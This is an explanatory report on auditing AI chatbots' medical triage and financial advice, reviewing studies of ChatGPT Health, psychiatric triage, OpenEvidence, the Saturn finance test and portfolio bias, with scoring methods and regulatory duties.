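Auditors usually start from a clinical guideline, and because guidelines change, they should record which edition each reference answer relies on. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) does this by citing two guidelines or reviews for each case. One case, a patient with very high blood pressure and a headache, relies on a 2017 US guideline that its publishers had replaced in August 2025, five months before the test. The new edition may well give the same answer, but an auditor has to check that it does.

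Clinicians also disagree, although the three physicians who set the reference answers for that study agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90. All three were among the study's authors, and one of them had compiled the guideline evidence that they all used. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 50 clinicians to rate 112 psychiatric cases from a short summary alone. Their kappa was 0.50, and two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time. Psychiatric cases may be harder to judge, but the first panel probably agreed more partly because its members used the same evidence.

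In doubtful cases, both studies accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. This is fairer, but it can make the test very easy. When Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted both "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and "go to the emergency department", 99.5% of answers passed. An auditor should therefore report results for clear and doubtful cases separately.

### Scoring errors by direction and severity

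Sending someone home with a heart attack is much worse than sending someone to hospital with indigestion, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Weilnhammer and colleagues number the levels of urgency from 1 (routine) to 4 (emergency) and calculate

directed error = level advised − reference level

A positive error is over-triage, meaning advice that is too urgent, and a negative error is under-triage. The two cancel out in an average, so the auditor also needs the rate of each.

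To compare two systems, the auditor has to decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless hospital visit. Suppose 20 of 200 patients have an emergency and the rest can stay at home:

| System | Emergencies missed | Needless hospital visits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 18 | 89% |
| B | 1 | 45 | 77% |

If a missed emergency does w times as much harm as a needless visit, the total harm is 4w + 18 from A's errors and w + 45 from B's. System B is better whenever w is above 9, although it makes about twice as many errors. With the same weight, sending a patient to hospital does less expected harm than not sending them when the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + w), which is 10% for w = 9.

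The mix of cases also affects how to interpret accuracy. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% overall accuracy, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

Severity needs its own score, because two answers can be wrong in the same direction but differ greatly in danger. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a test of 100 clinical cases with standards set by 29 physicians. The share of responses that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, both since superseded. No patients were involved, so these figures describe what could happen if someone followed the advice.

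### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it two to four days later, when it ran on a small version of GPT-5 that newer models have replaced.

The study used 30 clinical scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and vital signs. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes (short written cases) appeared under 16 conditions, which combined two races, two genders, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 prompts once, in a new conversation, by choosing one of four levels of urgency.

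Half of the vignettes had a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Answers | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Most news coverage concerned the last row, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 answers.

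The other widely reported result was that a remark playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a change in advice by 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). This applies only to the doubtful cases. There, the advice departed from its baseline in 13.3% of answers with the remark and 3.3% without it, a difference of ten percentage points. (The odds ratio is much larger than these percentages suggest because it compares answers within the same case. Calculated from the totals, it would be about 4.5.)

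The effect on safety was smaller than the odds ratio suggests. All but 3 of the 480 answers to doubtful cases recommended at least the lowest level of care that the physicians considered safe, so nearly all the changes were between acceptable answers. Only 21 of the 40 changes, with or without the remark, were towards less urgent care. In the clear cases that needed prompt care, under-triage was a little less common with the remark (13% against 18%), but the difference was not significant.

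Race and gender had no significant effect, unlike in Omar and colleagues' earlier tests of other models, but this result is inconclusive. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of its answers and White patients in 14.3%, and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53. The figures for women and men were the same.

### Whether the same cases failed each time

The 64 emergency answers came from only two scenarios, and the study's supplement gives the results for each. Diabetic ketoacidosis, in the table, is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

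| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Worsening asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 errors. All 16 versions of a vignette had identical clinical facts, so these runs resemble 16 samples from slightly different prompts, and the asthma errors are nearly self-consistent. A majority vote over each set of 16 would have been wrong on both asthma vignettes and right on both diabetes vignettes, lowering the error rate from 52% to 50%.

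The explanations were also alike. ChatGPT Health repeatedly noted that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences and wasn't using the neck muscles to breathe, and concluded that a doctor's visit within two days was enough.

The headline figure is therefore much less precise than it would be if the 64 answers were independent. By the formula for correlated samples used earlier, they carry about as much information as six independent answers (ρ is about 0.62). The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%, and this range doesn't account for the fact that two medical conditions can't represent emergencies in general.

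A second fault was even more consistent. ChatGPT Health could show a banner with a crisis line when a user mentioned suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 vignettes involving such thoughts, 16 times each, and the banner never appeared for ten of them. One pair of vignettes described a patient who had thought of a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 runs when the prompt gave only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. Repeating only one of these prompts would not have revealed the inconsistency.

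### The reviewers' criticisms and OpenAI's reply

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies. One reviewer pointed out that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. Another objected that only four vignettes were clear emergencies and that the prompts didn't resemble what patients write.

In response, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Including these cases lowers the rate of missed emergencies from 52% to 17% (33 of 192), so the rate depends heavily on which cases are chosen. The researchers ran the extra tests more than two weeks after the others, possibly on a different version of the model.

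The reviewer who had raised the issue of sample size still wasn't satisfied, and wrote that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" because most of the variations hardly affected the output.

The reviewers also checked whether the model's stated confidence could help identify wrong answers. Confidence averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it did not predict accuracy among answers to the same vignette.

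OpenAI objected mainly to the format. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company added that the product is designed for follow-up questions and answers, and that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety. The prompts did forbid clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users give less complete information, so performance in practice is unlikely to be better. Resolving the disagreement would require a test that varies the format.

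### Changing the answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran such a test. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and so on, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded. They also used rewritten versions, checked by a physician, that sounded more like a patient but contained the same facts. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department, out of 12 answers per vignette. Two model judges converted each free-text answer to a level, and the table gives both counts where they differed.

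| Vignette | Original prompt | Patient's words, free-text answer | Patient's words, one-letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Emergencies missed | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-text format produced about the same miss rate as the original study, but for a different reason. In every one of these "misses", the model told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner. In many, it said to be seen that day and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The judges had to reduce such a plan to a single letter. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report,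 and a test with only one message can't score what happens after the patient does so.

In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, forcing a one-letter answer had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 one-letter answers and recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An auditor who sampled only one-letter answers would have recorded a self-consistent error for Gemini and concluded that it didn't recognise the emergency. It makes sense for auditors to vary the answer format as well as the wording of a question.

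*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of three small open-weight models to find the cause of these apparent failures. While the models processed the text, information about whether a case was an emergency was easy to read from their internal states, regardless of the answer format. That information was weaker when the models chose a letter as their answer. This suggests that the format affects how a model selects its answer more than how it understands the case.

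Models failed the symptoms-only asthma vignette in every format, and ChatGPT Health failed it too. The reference answer may be at fault again, because the physician who audited these results did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible advice for either asthma vignette. Errors on the version with test results are harder to excuse. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a raised carbon dioxide level and a low peak flow as signs of approaching respiratory failure, and all six newer models chose the emergency department every time with the original prompt. So at least 13 of ChatGPT Health's 28 asthma errors were probably real mistakes, though that judgement favours two guidelines over one physician's opinion.

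### Systems that err on the cautious side

OpenEvidence is a search-based assistant for physicians. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave it the same 960 prompts. (Two of the researchers, Omar and Klang, had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.)

| Result | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
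| Home cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Odds ratio for remarks playing down symptoms | 11.7 | 1.08 |
| Answers without a triage level | not reported | 6.8% |

OpenEvidence missed 25% of emergencies when the prompt lacked test results and none when it included them. It was right on 71.3% of the clear cases for which it gave a level. Counting its refusals as failures would lower that to about 67%, close to ChatGPT Health's 66%. Judged by accuracy alone, the two systems would then look the same, although one missed four times as many emergencies as the other.

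The refusals all concerned mild cases described without test results, so they did little to reduce missed emergencies. OpenEvidence was less cautious in a much smaller test, reported in *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, where it over-triaged 20% of cases and under-triaged 10%.

A bias toward caution may be common. Weilnhammer and colleagues found it in all 15 chatbots they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded). The chatbots missed 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), but in 763 of their 786 errors they recommended more urgent care than was needed. On average, their advice was about half a level too urgent.

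Repeating the questions did not weaken this bias. When the researchers sent each message to the chatbots two more times, the three sets of answers were almost identical, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97. Stated confidence didn't help identify the errors either, because it was high in 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

The bias may be fairly easy to correct, because the chatbots mostly ranked the cases in the right order and differed in where they set the cutoffs between levels. The researchers fitted a rule for each chatbot that converted the levels it assigned into more accurate ones. When they applied these rules to new messages about the same cases, accuracy rose and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. The researchers haven't shown that the rules would work on new cases. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more, so some of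 the excess caution may be needed to avoid missing emergencies.

Newer models still differ a good deal on high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of its 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. All three models have since been superseded. With only 50 answers per model, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

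### Near-perfect consistency on a gastroenterology exam

Triage has only a few possible answers, which may make agreement look higher than it would elsewhere. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* (Simsek, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 203 specialist exam questions with five options each, and put every question to each model five times. The models date from January 2025 or earlier and are long superseded.

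Average agreement was at least 98.4% for every model. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 84.0% for ChatGPT-o1. On questions about examining patients, it ranged from 47.7% to 76.9%:

| Model | Average agreement, all questions | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, clinical examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o1 | 99.6% | 84.0% | 76.9% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 98.4% | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.5% | 79.0% | 53.8% |
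| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.7% | 68.5% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 77.2% | 47.7% |

Llama 3.1 was right on 91.2% of diagnosis questions but on fewer than half of those about clinical examination, despite near-perfect consistency. The percentages imply that the clinical examination category had only about 13 questions, so the exact gaps between models are uncertain.

Overall, ChatGPT-o1 gave the same answer all five times on 98% of questions, yet 16% of its answers were wrong. Even if every answer to the remaining 2% of questions was wrong, at least 87% of its errors must have come from questions where it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

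Agreement between the models was more useful. When more than 90% of the 25 answers to a question matched, the most common answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 55% when only 50% to 60% matched. But a majority vote over all 25 was right on 84.2% of questions, hardly better than ChatGPT-o1 by itself.

### Evidence from systems in use

Exam questions and written cases leave out the patient, who may omit a symptom or ignore the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised study of how well members of the public do with a chatbot's help. Healthcare Brew, apparently describing this study, reports that triage was wrong most of the time. An audit of the model alone can therefore overestimate how good the advice will be in practice.

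*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies of tools that real patients have used, some of which predate today's chatbots. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. The 2% figure may be low because it counted only cases with potential for harm. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event due to the tool, but how encouraging that is depends on how well each study could follow its patients. In one study, 53% of the people whom the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency visit in the next 48 hours, and we can't tell from the records whether they ignored good advice or received bad advice.

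OpenAI probably runs the largest monitoring effort. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that automated monitors check live health conversations. The share of responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The monitors may also make the same factual errors as the models they check, as model judges often do.

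These figures also go out of date quickly. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that when OpenAI opened the health features to US users in July 2026, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a different model in January, so their results don't show whether these models also make the asthma error.

### What regulators require after release

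Medical device laws in the US, UK and EU apply to software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", so a general chatbot may be exempt from rules that apply to a specialised tool giving the same advice.

In the US, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets makers of AI software agree on planned changes with it in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency advised these makers to plan how they will monitor performance after release.

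Stricter British regulations took effect in June 2025. They require manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices in use, under a written plan, and to report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation contains similar duties. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but this part of the Act does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The first date is for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage. The second is for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. Until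 the duties apply, a European hospital that buys a triage assistant outside the scope of device law would have to write any monitoring duties into the contract.

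## Auditing financial advice

Some financial questions have one official answer, while others have several that good advisers could defend. An auditor should separate these two kinds of question before testing a model, because each needs a different check.

| Kind of question | Example | Reference answer | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | How much can I pay into a pension? | Official figure for the right tax year | An old or invented rule |
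| Calculation | When will I have repaid this debt? | Result from software | A wrong method or input |
| Suitability | How much should I hold in equities? | A range of acceptable answers | A tilt across many clients |

Many requests combine all three. A client who asks whether she can retire at 60 needs to know when she can draw her pension, how long her savings would last and how much investment risk to take. It makes sense to grade these parts separately, because progress on one may not carry over to another. Gies Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) reports that a follow-up study of ChatGPT found better maths in the newer version but the same financial risks. (Both versions have since been superseded.)

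### A pension rule that has changed

In the UK, most people can pay up to £60,000 a year into pensions, including their employer's contributions, before they face a tax charge. This limit, the annual allowance, was £40,000 from April 2014 to April 2023. A model that learned mainly from pages written in those nine years could still give the old figure.

To test for this, an auditor could describe a client in England who earns £100,000, has never drawn on a pension and has no unused allowance from earlier years. She wants to contribute £45,000, and her employer will add £10,000. The auditor would then ask whether the £55,000 total is within the limit. It is, but it exceeds the old limit by £15,000. If she cut her own contributions by that amount, she would give up £6,000 of tax relief this year.

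Suppose the model gives the old figure 97% of the time. The checks would probably turn out like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 samples | All 15 give £40,000 in 63% of audits, and a majority do in practically all |
| Rewording | Still £40,000 |
| Stated confidence | Probably high |
| A second model | Exposes the error only if that model gives the new figure |
| Current guidance from the UK tax authority | Gives £60,000 and exposes the error |

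The before-and-after test described earlier can help find the cause. A model that answers £40,000 for both 2022–23 and 2026–27 has missed the change, while one that answers £60,000 for both is applying the new rule to the past.

The auditor should test the assistant as clients use it, with web search on if they have it. A commentator in MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* says a chatbot asked about the current state pension will probably cite GOV.UK. Extra help in the prompt can also distort the result. When the Open Data Institute (ODI) compared models' answers with GOV.UK, giving the models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate.

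### Calculations

Suppose a client owes £5,000, pays interest of 2% a month and repays £200 a month. The number of months needed to clear the debt is

n = −ln(1 − rB/P) / ln(1 + r)

where B is the balance, r the monthly interest rate and P the monthly payment. The answer is about 35 months. Slips in arithmetic will often differ between samples, but a model that ignores interest will answer 25 months every time. Software can expose both errors.

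The auditor has to establish the inputs first. If the client had said "24% APR", the correct answer would be about 34 months, because a UK APR already includes compounding, so 24% a year is only 1.81% a month. Correct arithmetic can still rest on the wrong rule, as with the lease question from Krumdick and colleagues.

### The Saturn test

*Artificial Authority* (2026), by the UK financial technology firm Saturn, tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings, and found mistakes in 57% of answers on average. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn ran each question five times, collected more than 10,000 answers, and left one retired model out of the headline figure.

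An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs eight such elements, even a model that includes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only 43% of the time, which happens to be the average pass rate that Saturn reported.

| Group | Wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|
| Easiest questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 46% |
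| Hard questions (interacting tax rules, precise figures) | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best overall) | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 82% |

Newer models have since replaced both of the Claude models in the table.

More than half of the failures were omissions: 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers), and outdated rules made up 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers). The 57% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot states something false, and a worse estimate of how often it would cost someone money.

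Some of the errors would have been expensive, though. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that one model invented a rule allowing people to stop repaying a student loan if they moved abroad, and that some models missed tax changes that were about to take effect. An audit should therefore include rules with a known future start date as well as rules that have already changed.

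The five runs could show which errors repeat, but an average pass rate can't. If each answer independently had a 57% chance of failing, only about 6% of questions would get five failing answers. A much higher share would mean the failures cluster on particular questions, but not necessarily that the same error repeats, since five incomplete answers to one question may each omit something different.

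Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result, because evidence that public chatbots are unreliable could help its sales. It serves more than 750 advice firms, and Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) describes the AI product it sells to them. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it would be useful for independent graders to mark the same answers, along with some written by human advisers.

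### Suitability as a reference standard

Advice is suitable if it fits the client's goals, finances and willingness to take risk. This standard rules out some recommendations, such as putting next month's rent into shares, but it usually leaves a range of acceptable ones.

Economic theory can suggest a figure within that range, although the figure depends on a quantity that nobody can measure exactly. In a simple model that ignores wages and taxes, the best share of savings to hold in equities is

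share = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here μ − r is the extra return expected from equities, σ is their volatility and γ is the client's aversion to risk. With an extra return of 4% a year and a volatility of 18%, the best equity share is 62% if γ is 2 and 41% if γ is 3. Two advisers who judge the same client's risk aversion slightly differently could therefore defend answers about 20 percentage points apart.

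An auditor can handle this by having experts set an acceptable range for each client, and then measuring

tilt = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − mᵢ)

where aᵢ is the model's average recommendation for client i, mᵢ is the middle of the experts' range, and n is the number of clients. Suppose the ranges are all 20 points wide, and the model's recommendations for 200 clients average 7 points above the middle, with a standard deviation of 10. Most of the recommendations fall within their ranges. But the 95% interval for the tilt is 5.6 to 8.4 points, so the model clearly leans towards equities. Experts can lean too, which is a reason to compare the results with a second standard.

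The economic model mentioned earlier, from Choukhmane and colleagues, is much fuller, including wages, job loss, taxes and an uncertain lifespan. By that standard, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash (both since superseded) gave better advice than most people follow on their own. More than 99% of the simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice held equities, and their equity share declined after age 45.

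GPT-5.2 let portfolios drift with the market when it should have recommended rebalancing. Replacing people's own prompts with a detailed one written by the researchers improved its advice on spending but not on rebalancing, so vague prompts don't explain the rebalancing error.

### Tilts that affect every client

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for clients with three ages and three attitudes to risk. They ran each combination of age and risk attitude ten times on each chatbot. The table compares the 270 portfolios with a global stock fund.

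| Measure | Chatbots | World fund |
|---|---|---|
| US share of equities | over 93% | 59% |
| Largest holdings that were also among the most heavily traded | up to 28% | 9% |
| Active investments, including single shares | over 51% | 0% |

The portfolios also had higher fees and more money in technology. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed similar tilts in a later check, though all five models tested now have newer replacements. Telling ChatGPT "I don't want to pay any management fees" lowered the share of active investments only to about 48%.

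Winder and colleagues counted bonds and money market investments as active, so a cautious portfolio could score as highly active without any stock-picking. They also gave the amount in dollars, which may have led the chatbots to assume an American client. An auditor could separate a preference for US shares from a preference for the client's home market by moving the same client to Germany or Japan and changing the currency.

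The heavily traded holdings, which the researchers treat as a sign of trend-chasing, could instead reflect a preference for big companies, which are often among the most traded. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that most models preferred large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against recent trends. Models also do not always favour the market that dominates their training data. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research in which US-trained models made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms.

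Models may favour particular providers too. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, 0.4% of people mentioned Vanguard or its products, but 6% of the answers did. For iShares, the figures were 0% and 2.9%. (Vanguard's researchers ran the rewording study described earlier.) Naming a cheap, diversified fund isn't bad advice, and large providers would come up often even without a bias. A better test would compare these figures with each provider's market share, or use the brand-name swap described earlier.

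*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* found that, among asset classes, every model it tested gave cryptocurrencies the smallest share of the money, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, long superseded, gave the most to stocks. Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, found a pattern of internal activity linked to Bitcoin in Gemma 3, which has also been superseded. Strengthening the pattern raised Bitcoin's share of recommended portfolios by 5.2 percentage points, and weakening it lowered the share by 4.6 points. These results show that a model's internal activity can shift its advice even when the prompt doesn't mention Bitcoin, but they don't show that the unaltered model recommends too much Bitcoin.

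Firms can check each portfolio against the client's profile before the client sees it, an approach *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) studies. This check can stop an extreme recommendation, but a limit on each portfolio won't reveal a tilt that stays within the limit for every client.

### Why later returns are a poor test

A portfolio's tilt can look like good judgement while the shares it favours are doing well. Over the 18 months after Winder and colleagues collected their data, the risk-adjusted returns of the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did not differ significantly from those of the world fund. The researchers attribute this to a boom in technology shares and warn that the same concentration could cause large losses in a downturn.

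Auditors would also need far too many years of returns to separate skill from luck. Suppose high fees make a portfolio lag the market by an average of one percentage point a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 8 points. After five years, the portfolio has a 39% chance of being ahead of the market. Establishing the shortfall with reasonable confidence would take about 250 years of returns. Adding more clients who hold the same portfolio wouldn't help, since they all get the same returns.

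Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily recommendations on 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. When all three models covered the same stock, the recommendation was a unanimous "Buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so by the formula for correlated checkers, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones.

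The correlation is so high partly because identical calls must be right or wrong together. The figures also leave out days when any of the three recommended holding, and over a quarter of all DeepSeek's calls were "Sell". Still, unanimous "Buy" calls were right only 7 to 9 percentage points more often than these stocks rose anyway. Nvidia's share price fell 47% from 7 October to 20 November, so the same advice to buy could look right or wrong depending on when someone checked.

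Auditors should judge advice by what the adviser could have known at the time. They can ask whether the client could afford a loss, whether the portfolio was diversified, and what it cost. If a client needs a house deposit in a year, advice to put all of that money in shares is unsuitable even if shares then rise by 20%.

### Tools that disagree with one another

A 2026 University of Georgia study found that the financial advice people get can depend on which chatbot they ask. The researchers gave seven chatbots the same three requests, about emergency savings, withdrawals in retirement, and a $300,000 portfolio for a cautious 30-year-old (Peat, 2026, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*). They then changed only the person's race and gender. They used the free versions in August 2025 (Quartz, 2026), so newer models have since replaced those tested.

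For one household with an income of $100,000, the recommended emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. Claude recommended the highest figure, whatever the person's race or gender. It therefore passed the paired test on this question, even though its recommendation was about $10,000 above the average of the other tools.

Chatbots can differ like this even if each one is perfectly consistent. An emergency fund is usually a number of months multiplied by monthly spending. As Peat describes it, the request gave the household's income but not its spending, so each tool had to make an assumption. Three months at $6,500 gives $19,500, and six months at $6,250 gives $37,500. Suppose three tools each keep to their own assumption, and a planner who knows the household's spending recommends six months at $6,500, or $39,000:

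| Tool | Answer in all ten samples | Agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $19,500 | 100% | −$19,500 |
| B | $27,000 | 100% | −$12,000 |
| C | $37,500 | 100% | −$1,500 |

Comparing the three tools' answers shows that at least two are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones or that all three are too low. Their average, $28,000, is less accurate than C's answer.

Agreement between tools also needs checking. Peat reports that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year, while Quartz says that two suggested 5% for some people. Either way, 4% is a well-known rule of thumb, so the tools that repeat it haven't each calculated it independently.

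Some differences by race were large. Quartz reports that DeepSeek recommended putting 75% in bonds for a household led by a Black man and 30% for households led by a white man or woman. The study used only one portfolio scenario, so it can't show whether that gap would recur for other clients. An auditor would also need repeated samples to rule out chance.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) uses a design better suited to finding patterns. It gave the same 1,000 invented client profiles to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all since superseded, and asked them to choose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for each client. Because the profiles vary in many details at once, an auditor can estimate how much each detail affects a model's choice and compare the models directly.

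### What regulators expect of firms

Firms that use a model to advise clients remain responsible for the advice. In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, covered generative AI in its December 2025 oversight report. According to Chen, FINRA expects firms to have a formal governance programme and human review of what customers see. The report explains how existing rules, such as the duty to supervise, apply to AI, and doesn't create new ones. It suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and check regularly for errors and bias.

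Each year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees larger investment advisers, publishes a list of what its examiners will look at. For fiscal year 2026, the list includes whether firms describe their AI accurately and whether automated tools give advice that fits clients' investment profiles. The second item is a suitability test, so a firm with only an accuracy score would struggle to show that its tools pass.

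In 2011, US bank regulators issued general guidance on model risk. They asked banks to review whether a model's design is sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They also asked that people independent of the developers challenge the results. Regulators revise such guidance, so a bank has to check which edition is in force and whether it covers generative AI. For investment advice, auditors should compare outputs with the rules and the client's circumstances, because market returns are a poor measure of the advice's quality.

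In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether some groups do worse than others. In Pensions Age's *AI tools repeatedly give wrong answers on pensions, research finds*, the communications firm Quietroom warns that this responsibility extends to outcomes involving AI. Paired tests and separate error rates for each group are obvious ways to gather evidence for this monitoring.

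None of these documents sets a number of samples or an acceptable error rate, so each firm has to choose both and be able to justify its choices.

### Chatbots outside these rules

General chatbots mostly fall outside this system. According to MoneyWeek, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't regulate AI tools. In August 2026, the FCA warned young investors about relying on them, after research found that four in five 18- to 40-year-olds had used AI to inform investment decisions. In *FCA: Don't let AI gamble with your financial future*, Hawker (2026) points out that AI-generated investment advice has no safety net. By contrast, clients of an authorised adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. In the EU, investment advice requires authorisation, and Euronews (2025) reported that no publicly available AI tool had it. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit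 scoring but not investment advice.

The difference also affects what an auditor can do:

| | Supervised adviser | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Client's circumstances | The firm has to ask about them | The user decides what to mention |
| Past advice | The firm's auditor can search its records | An outside auditor can only run new tests |
| After an error | The firm can find the clients affected | Outsiders can't find the users affected |

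Missing information can make financial advice seriously unsuitable. In Choukhmane and colleagues' survey, only 34% of people mentioned a dollar amount when they described their finances. Auditors of a general chatbot should therefore test it with incomplete requests and record whether it asks for the missing facts, states its assumptions or recommends a portfolio without doing either.
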